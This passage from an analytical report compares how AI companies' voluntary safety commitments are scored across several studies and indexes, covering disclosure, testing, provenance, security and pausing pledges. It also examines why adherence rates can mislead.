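The domain names can mislead readers comparing them with the White House list. In that list, "information sharing" meant passing non-public warnings to governments and competitors. The institute's domain of that name mostly covers what a company tells the public, such as whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. It also covers lobbying on AI laws. "Existential safety" covers research and plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

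### Two studies of what developers publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. Each report was scored on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. A report got 0 on a subject it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little on the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

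Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, while evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.62. Part of this gap seems to come from the scoring method, which gives a developer a zero for every subject it leaves out but excludes missing outside evaluations from the average.

The second study, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 documents. Its reviewers judged how much progress the organisations made between 2025 and 2026 on four practices: sharing information on how people use models, sharing research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. They rated the leading organisations separately from the rest.

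These ratings describe change, so an organisation that has made "significant progress" may still not disclose much. Partnership on AI also has ties to the industry. According to the Brennan Center's notes, Meta helped found it, Google and Amazon take part, and Microsoft and OpenAI have given it grants.

### The results side by side

The table also includes METR's comparison of 12 safety frameworks.

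| Type | Scoring | Evidence from | Denominator | Result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | White House list | To December 2024 | 112 points | 64% | No |
| | Election accord | May 2024 to January 2025 | 23 companies | 26% fully met | |
| | Release reports | 2018 to 2025 | 186 reports | 0.72 out of 3 | |
| | AI Safety Index, information sharing | To June 2026 | 9 companies | 1.6 out of 4.3 | |
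| Testing before release | White House list | To December 2024 | 48 points | 35% | Yes, all are low |
| | Election accord | May 2024 to January 2025 | 21 companies | 29% fully met | |
| | AI Safety Index, risk assessment | To June 2026 | 9 companies | 1.0 out of 4.3 | |
| Model security | White House list | To December 2024 | 48 points | 17% (23% with Palantir's default points) | Not comparable |
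| | METR's comparison | To December 2025 | 12 frameworks | 92% promise it | |
| Information sharing | White House list | To December 2024 | 64 points | 53% | Partly |
| | Election accord | May 2024 to January 2025 | 27 companies | 33% fully met | |
| | Partnership on AI, incident reports | 2025 to 2026 | 13 organisations | Moderate progress by leaders, limited by the rest | |
| Provenance | White House list | To December 2024 | 64 points | 92% | Yes, for companies with image models |
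| | Election accord | May 2024 to January 2025 | 24 companies | 46% fully met | |
| Safety research | White House list | To December 2024 | 16 companies | 75% | No |
| | AI Safety Index, existential safety | To June 2026 | 9 companies | 0.4 out of 4.3 | |
| Pausing | METR's comparison | To December 2025 | 12 frameworks | 67% set conditions for halting development | Yes, allowing for the dates |
| | AI Safety Index | To June 2026 | 9 companies | 4 had weakened or voided pledges | |

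### Public reporting: a high score and falling disclosure

Public reporting was the second-best category on the White House list, at 64 per cent, but "transparency to the public" was the worst of the eight commitments in the election accord. Companies that signed the accord were asked to report different information, such as their policies on deceptive election content and how much of it they had removed. Adobe runs a transparency centre but was rated only "partly met", because the centre mostly covers content policies and government requests for information.

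Other evidence suggests that disclosure has since got worse in some respects. The quarterly averages of Reuel and colleagues can be combined into yearly ones, counting only what developers published at release:

| Year | Release reports | All seven subjects | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 1.59 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
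| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

The fall could partly reflect a growing number of developers with thin reports, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta's bias score fell from 3 for Llama 2 to 1 for Llama 4, and Google's fell from 3 for PaLM 2 to 1 for Gemini 2.5. However, Meta still got a 3 on environmental costs for Llama 4, and the average bias score across all developers recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though that quarter had only 11 releases.

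The grades for information sharing also fell between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition. Six of the eight companies in both editions got a lower grade, including Anthropic (from A− to B+) and OpenAI (from B to B−). Google DeepMind's grade rose from C to B− and Meta's from D− to D+. The average for the eight fell from about 2.0 to 1.7. This is weaker evidence of a decline than the release reports, because the panel gained a new member and a reviewer may have become stricter.

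Some disclosures were late or incomplete. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card that August. OpenAI left promised risk tiers out of three sets of release documents in 2026.

These findings don't contradict the White House score. Wang and colleagues looked at one flagship model per company, and four of their seven indicators cover capabilities, limitations and uses, which companies have commercial reasons to describe. Reuel and colleagues scored every release they found, gave more credit for more detail, and chose subjects that a company may prefer not to discuss. A developer they interviewed said that companies often run evaluations on these subjects only if they help sell the product or affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

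The choice of subjects can reverse the companies' ranking. Anthropic was the only company with all seven White House points for public reporting, and it has the institute's top grade for information sharing. But its release reports average 0.51, behind Meta (1.18), Google (1.17), DeepSeek (0.77) and OpenAI (0.74). Anthropic scored zero on environmental costs and on labour, which the White House list does not mention. DeepSeek, which the institute graded D−, scored higher than Anthropic mainly because it described its financial costs.

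Partnership on AI also found disclosure improving, but on a different subject, how people use AI models. Leading organisations made significant progress on publishing this information, and the public now has more of it, and more about possible effects on jobs, than ever before. The rest of the field's progress on usage information is listed as "limited" in one version of the report's summary table and "moderate" in another. The public still doesn't know how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are.

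A single rate for public reporting therefore depends heavily on which subjects are counted. Developers initially disclosed little about some subjects that could embarrass them, such as bias and environmental impact, and their disclosure on these has mostly declined.

### Testing before release

The White House list and the election accord give similar rates for testing, 35 and 29 per cent, and the institute's average for risk assessment is about a D. Despite these similar totals, the scorings disagree about individual companies.

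Wang and colleagues gave Inflection a zero for internal red-teaming because it had not shown that its tests covered all the required areas. The Brennan Center, however, rated it "commitment met" for assessing its models, based on an email that mentioned internal red-teaming and tests against misuse. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft the point for the White House commitment on internal red-teaming, but the Brennan Center rated it "not met" because none of its three reports on the accord mentioned risk evaluations of its existing models. Inflection probably did not test more thoroughly than Microsoft, but it answered the question about assessing its models and Microsoft didn't.

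The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked for more than companies had promised in either list. They marked companies down because none had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations.

OpenAI could keep its White House promise on testing by outside experts without satisfying the reviewers. The promise covers major public releases, so finishing the tests before the public launch would be enough. But OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use", which the reviewers counted as a gap because a dangerous model could do damage inside the company before anyone outside had tested it.

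### Provenance

The gap between 92 and 46 per cent on provenance is mostly due to which companies are counted. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum have image models: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Wang and colleagues gave all five full marks for watermarking, and the Brennan Center rated them all "commitment met". The accord's rate is lower because of other signatories, such as NetApp, Zefr and the social network X.

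Anthropic's results differ because the scorers used different rules. It has no audio or image models, so it got all four White House points by default. The Brennan Center rated the commitment "partly met" because Anthropic had described systems for detecting misuse but no tool for identifying where content came from. The scorers would have agreed if both had marked the commitment as not applicable.

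The scorers' agreement is limited evidence because both relied on the companies' own descriptions and neither tested whether the watermarks work. The institute includes watermarking among its indicators and praises Google DeepMind's, but it doesn't publish a separate grade for watermarking.

### Information sharing and model security

Wang and colleagues accepted membership of an industry group as evidence for several information-sharing indicators. The Brennan Center was stricter and gave Amazon only "partly met" for sharing across the industry, because Amazon had named groups it belonged to without describing anything it did in them.

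Excluding points given for membership alone lowers the White House rate from 53 to 31 per cent, close to the accord's 33 per cent, but the match is partly coincidental. Among the ten companies that signed both lists, six fully met the accord's promise. That promise was also easier to keep, because a company could meet it by sharing best practices or open-source tools, without warning anyone about a dangerous capability.

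Outsiders may find this type of commitment even harder to score in future. Partnership on AI observes that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly call for private disclosure. If companies give governments more confidential warnings, they will share more information, but documented fulfilment will stay the same.

Model security scores low on the White House list but very high in METR's comparison, where 11 of 12 frameworks contain security measures for model weights. Both figures can be right, because METR recorded what companies had promised, while Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that they had done it. The institute does not settle whether companies keep this commitment, because it says it cannot assess how much they invest in protecting their weights.

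Emails from Amazon and Google to the Brennan Center contain little that would have raised the companies' scores, even though they answer a direct request for specific actions on the White House commitments. Amazon's (2025) paragraph on security covers customers' data and private network connections, but not model weights. Google's reply addresses the security commitment directly, describing a general security framework, central security teams and a new industry coalition, but it doesn't mention any programme against insider threats. Both companies may have strong protections that they would rather not describe.

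### Safety research and pausing

Twelve of the 16 White House signatories got the point for advancing safety research, yet no company in the institute's index got better than a D+ for existential safety. These results are compatible because the institute's standard was much higher. A company could earn the White House point with a few papers, but the institute's reviewers also considered whether it had a credible plan for controlling much more capable systems. They credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for their research and their support of outside researchers, but one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

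Neither the White House list nor the election accord contains a promise to pause, so the only results on pausing come from the wording of companies' own frameworks. Eight of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison set conditions for halting development, but the institute's reviewers later found that four companies had retreated. Anthropic had replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its requirements if competitors behaved differently, Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had also backtracked. The two findings are compatible because the reviewers assessed the frameworks after several companies had rewritten theirs.

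Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. According to the institute, every such proposal depends on several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so a scorer could record these statements but could not say when any of them fell due.

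### Objections to the AI Safety Index

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. It releases its model weights, so businesses that use them can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that "open, independently scrutinized models" are a check on a few companies that decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

The objection has some merit. One indicator covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and such removal is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights. Partnership on AI notes that companies hosting their own services can track how people use their models, and that there are significant practical obstacles to reporting on the effects of open models. An open-weight developer may therefore have less to report.

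But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, set up a whistleblowing policy or answer a survey, and Mistral had done none of these by the institute's deadline. Mistral also scored poorly in the release-report study, averaging 0.32 compared with 0.86 for BigScience, an open research project. The index may exaggerate how far Mistral is behind, but releasing weights doesn't explain most of the missing documents.

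A second objection is that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI. Axios points out that several of its reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. At least two of the ten indicators for information sharing overlap with this campaigning. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that disagrees with the statement breaks no promise by refusing to sign it.

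The reviewers choose their own weights, so outsiders can't calculate how much these two indicators affected a grade. The likely bias is greatest in existential safety, where a grade depends on how dangerous the reviewer thinks future systems will be. It matters much less for findings that anyone can check, such as whether a company has published a framework or removed a pause pledge from it.

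## Does a higher adherence rate mean a more reliable company?

An adherence rate can be correct in every detail and still give the wrong impression, because each company decides how much to promise. Suppose that experts recommend 25 safety practices, and that two invented companies carry out only practices they have promised:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Practices promised | 20 | 3 |
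| Promises kept | 14 | 3 |
| Adherence rate | 70% | 100% |
| Share of the 25 practices carried out | 56% | 12% |

Company B has a perfect adherence rate, but Company A carries out nearly five times as many of the practices. Company A could also have reached 100 per cent, without making anyone safer, by promising only the 14 practices it carried out.

Three kept promises are also too few to show that B is more reliable than A. A company with a 70 per cent chance of keeping each promise would keep all three about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

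### Easy and vague promises

Scholars of international relations faced the same problem in the 1990s, when several found that states generally comply with their treaties even without much enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to make, and compared states to school orchestras. In their story, a school board member counts mistakes at concerts and finds that orchestras whose rehearsals were cut by 75 per cent play as well as those in a rival district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues call the equivalent of musical difficulty in treaties "depth", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

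Promises that require bigger changes are harder to enforce. Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 per cent, agree to lower it, and can punish cheating by raising it again. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A country's perfect record on a small cut is therefore poor evidence that it would stick to a large one. Similarly, a company that always publishes descriptions of its models might not keep a promise to hold back a profitable model, especially if that promise is voluntary and carries no penalty.

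Vague wording also makes a promise easy to keep. The American chemical industry's trade association set up the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after accidents such as Bhopal had damaged the industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, explains that the programme's codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to achieve an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" of unspecified size, a requirement a company could meet by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. King and Lenox warn that such a standard can act as a "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless companies look alike. Both kinds of company could have an adherence rate of 100 per cent under those codes.

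A scorer can exclude promises that are too vague for any evidence to test, but then the company's adherence rate doesn't reflect them. SaferAI found that the wording of safety frameworks often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, which suggests that many promises would be excluded.

A company's adherence rate can change when its promises do, as with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic moved some of its most demanding promises into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, including one to protect model weights against theft by hostile states. Anthropic also published a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "no hard commitments". Its remaining firm promises include maintaining protections it already had. Its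 adherence rate could therefore rise without any change in its conduct. However, it also added some promises that a scorer can easily check, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months.

### Whether publicising breaches discourages promises

Some people have suggested a public wall of shame for companies that break their promises. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, objects that this discourages companies from making specific promises that outsiders could show to be broken. He also thinks a company that has made several substantial promises and broken a few is usually preferable to one that has promised nothing. In the example above, a wall of shame would have six entries for Company A and none for Company B.

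Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, provides some evidence for the first problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" original policy if he had thought of later changes the way its critics do. He was defending his own decision, and he was complaining about the reaction to a revision rather than to a breach. Still, a company that expects people to treat every revision as a betrayal has a good reason to promise less. Criticism hasn't stopped companies from making promises altogether. Six signed a new accord in September 2026, but they later promised only to "aim" to have their board committees meet by the deadline.

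Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the right decision. He applies this to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy because people had relied on the old version, even though the company had always reserved the right to revise it. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

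Mowshowitz's argument weakens Stein-Perlman's second point. Company A may have attracted staff and goodwill with all 20 of its promises, including the six it broke, while Company B misled nobody. A is still probably the better company if the 14 practices it carries out matter. But if people took serious risks because they believed the six broken promises, A may have done more harm than a company that had made no such promises.

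One proposed remedy is a table with a column for each company and a row for each practice companies should adopt. Each cell would show whether the company follows the practice, has only promised it or has never promised it. Company A would have 14 cells marked "done", six marked "promised" and five marked "never promised", while B would have three marked "done" and 22 marked "never promised". The table would make A's advantage obvious and count a promise as better than no promise.

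A fair comparison would need two more categories. A promise that isn't due yet should be marked separately from a broken one, or a company could improve its column by promising all 25 practices and carrying out none. A practice that a company adopted without promising it should also have its own category, because it is good conduct but not a kept promise.

Stein-Perlman accepted that such a table would be progress, but thought it wouldn't help much. In his view, almost all commitments are too weak or vague, companies word them differently, and statements about the future are easy to make. He worries less about clear breaches than about companies that comply with weak policies while being unsafe, so he would rather look at how well prepared a company is.

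He is right about the "promised" cells, since a scorer would still have to decide whether "we may consider pausing" counts as a promise. His objection is weaker for the "done" cells, because whoever draws up the table can define each practice precisely, so a company can't earn the mark through its own vague wording. But a table that records what companies do, whether or not they promised it, no longer measures adherence.

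### Whether the company would have acted anyway

A company may keep a promise because it made the promise, or because it would have done the same thing anyway. Wang and colleagues attribute the White House signatories' full marks on reporting capabilities to market forces. NCC Group, a security consultancy, thought the main outcomes of the Seoul commitments fitted the "current practices of most frontier AI companies".

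A high adherence rate can be misleading, as research on a treaty obligation shows. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty agree, among other things, not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) examined up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories were free of restrictions in 1,004 of 1,354 yearly observations (74 per cent), compared with 420 of 1,746 (24 per cent) for non-signatories. The gap of 50 percentage points seems to show that signing had a large effect.

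But most of the change came before states signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before signing. After accounting for other measurable differences, von Stein could not distinguish states in the last four years before signing from those that had already signed. Using a statistical method that also allows for causes nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, she concluded that the legal promise itself did little to constrain states.

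The treaty may have changed countries' behaviour before they signed it, so the timing doesn't prove that it was useless. The IMF usually urged countries to remove their restrictions before signing, and some may have done so in order to sign.

The dates also make it hard to tell whether the commitments changed what AI companies did. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announced the first commitments, as Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Four large companies are unlikely to have planned a joint organisation in five days. They may have planned it independently of the commitments, or in response to the White House talks that produced them. Membership later earned companies several points for information sharing, and a comparison of conduct before and after the signing date would credit those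 points to the commitments.

A better test would score signatories and similar non-signatories by the same criteria before and after the signing. Suppose the signatories' average rose from 40 to 53 per cent while the non-signatories' rose from 30 to 40 per cent. Signatories would have improved by 13 percentage points and non-signatories by ten, so only the extra three points would be evidence that signing made a difference.

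This test would be hard to run on the White House list because nearly all the leading American developers signed it. Developers that did not sign, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, differ from the signatories in size, country and business model. They may also have copied the signatories' practices, in which case the comparison would understate the commitments' effect.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments, but they scored companies' conduct only once, so they can't tell whether the commitments changed it. They recommend that each company publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the company changed its actions because of it.

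The dates are stronger evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. Meta published its first framework shortly before the deadline, and xAI had only a draft ready. Companies that had planned to publish anyway would have had little reason to rush to do so in the same few weeks. The deadline therefore probably made some companies publish, but we can't tell from the dates whether they changed how they develop models.

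People inside a company can sometimes see effects that outsiders can't. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's old policy made its models harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses. He says researchers prioritized systems that screen conversations for these uses, largely because of the policy. The stated goal also helped coordinate teams with other priorities, for example when customers complained about the screening or asked for exemptions. His account is valuable because it describes how the promise changed people's work, but he helped design such policies.

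Karnofsky also worries that the policy's focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements to its general security. A company can change its conduct to keep a promise and still put its effort into the wrong things.

A company's reason for keeping its commitments matters to a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary promises, because a company that keeps a promise only while doing so is profitable will probably stop when the incentives change. A customer who cares only whether the company tests its models today can ignore the reason.

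### Serious and minor breaches

Suppose a company keeps nine promises to publish reports and breaks its one promise to pause development of a dangerous model. Its adherence rate is 90 per cent. If a scorer counts the pause as ten reports, the rate falls to 9 ÷ 19, or 47 per cent. If the scorer counts it as 50 reports, the rate is 9 ÷ 59, or 15 per cent.

Equal weights are hard to defend here, because a missing report rarely does as much damage as a dangerous model. But informed people disagree about how much a promise to pause is worth:

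- Karnofsky never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone while others carried on. He might give the promise little or no weight.
- Williams and Freund think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They worry less than some critics do, because they had already doubted that the company would pause, and the old policy let it relax its safeguards if competitors didn't match them.
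- Mowshowitz sees the change as the end of an experiment in which Anthropic restrained itself. He would presumably give the promise a heavy weight.

A weighted rate therefore includes the scorer's opinion of what makes AI safe. That is acceptable if the scorer publishes the weights and the unweighted results, so that readers can apply their own weights. It is better to report a separate rate for each type of commitment and describe any serious breach in words. Readers can then see the broken promise to pause without accepting anyone's view that it equals ten reports, or 50.

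### Why it is still worth counting

Without a count, the public has to rely on what companies say about themselves. Meta and Salesforce both said they had met certain commitments, but Wang and colleagues checked the documents and withheld points for those commitments. Readers of the paper can look up the reason for each score and dispute it, which is much harder to do with a general claim that a company takes safety seriously.

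Counting how often companies keep their promises also helps those promises work. Karnofsky originally hoped safety frameworks could succeed without unbreakable rules, because he expected companies to try hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set for themselves. A company faces that embarrassment only if someone notices the failure. On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman urges developers to announce good practices and show that they follow them, partly because this makes developers more likely to act and encourages competitors to do the same.

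Some evidence from other technology companies suggests that scoring can be useful to campaigners. Ranking Digital Rights has scored such companies since 2015 on how well they respect their users' rights. According to Wang and colleagues, Kogen studied the 2018 index through internal documents and interviews, including with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that it gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. This does not by itself show that the index improved companies' conduct.

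Scorers also find promises that need rewriting, such as "protect children" and the promise on red-teaming. The White House text doesn't specify how much red-teaming is enough. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company. For example, a 2024 White House agreement on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.
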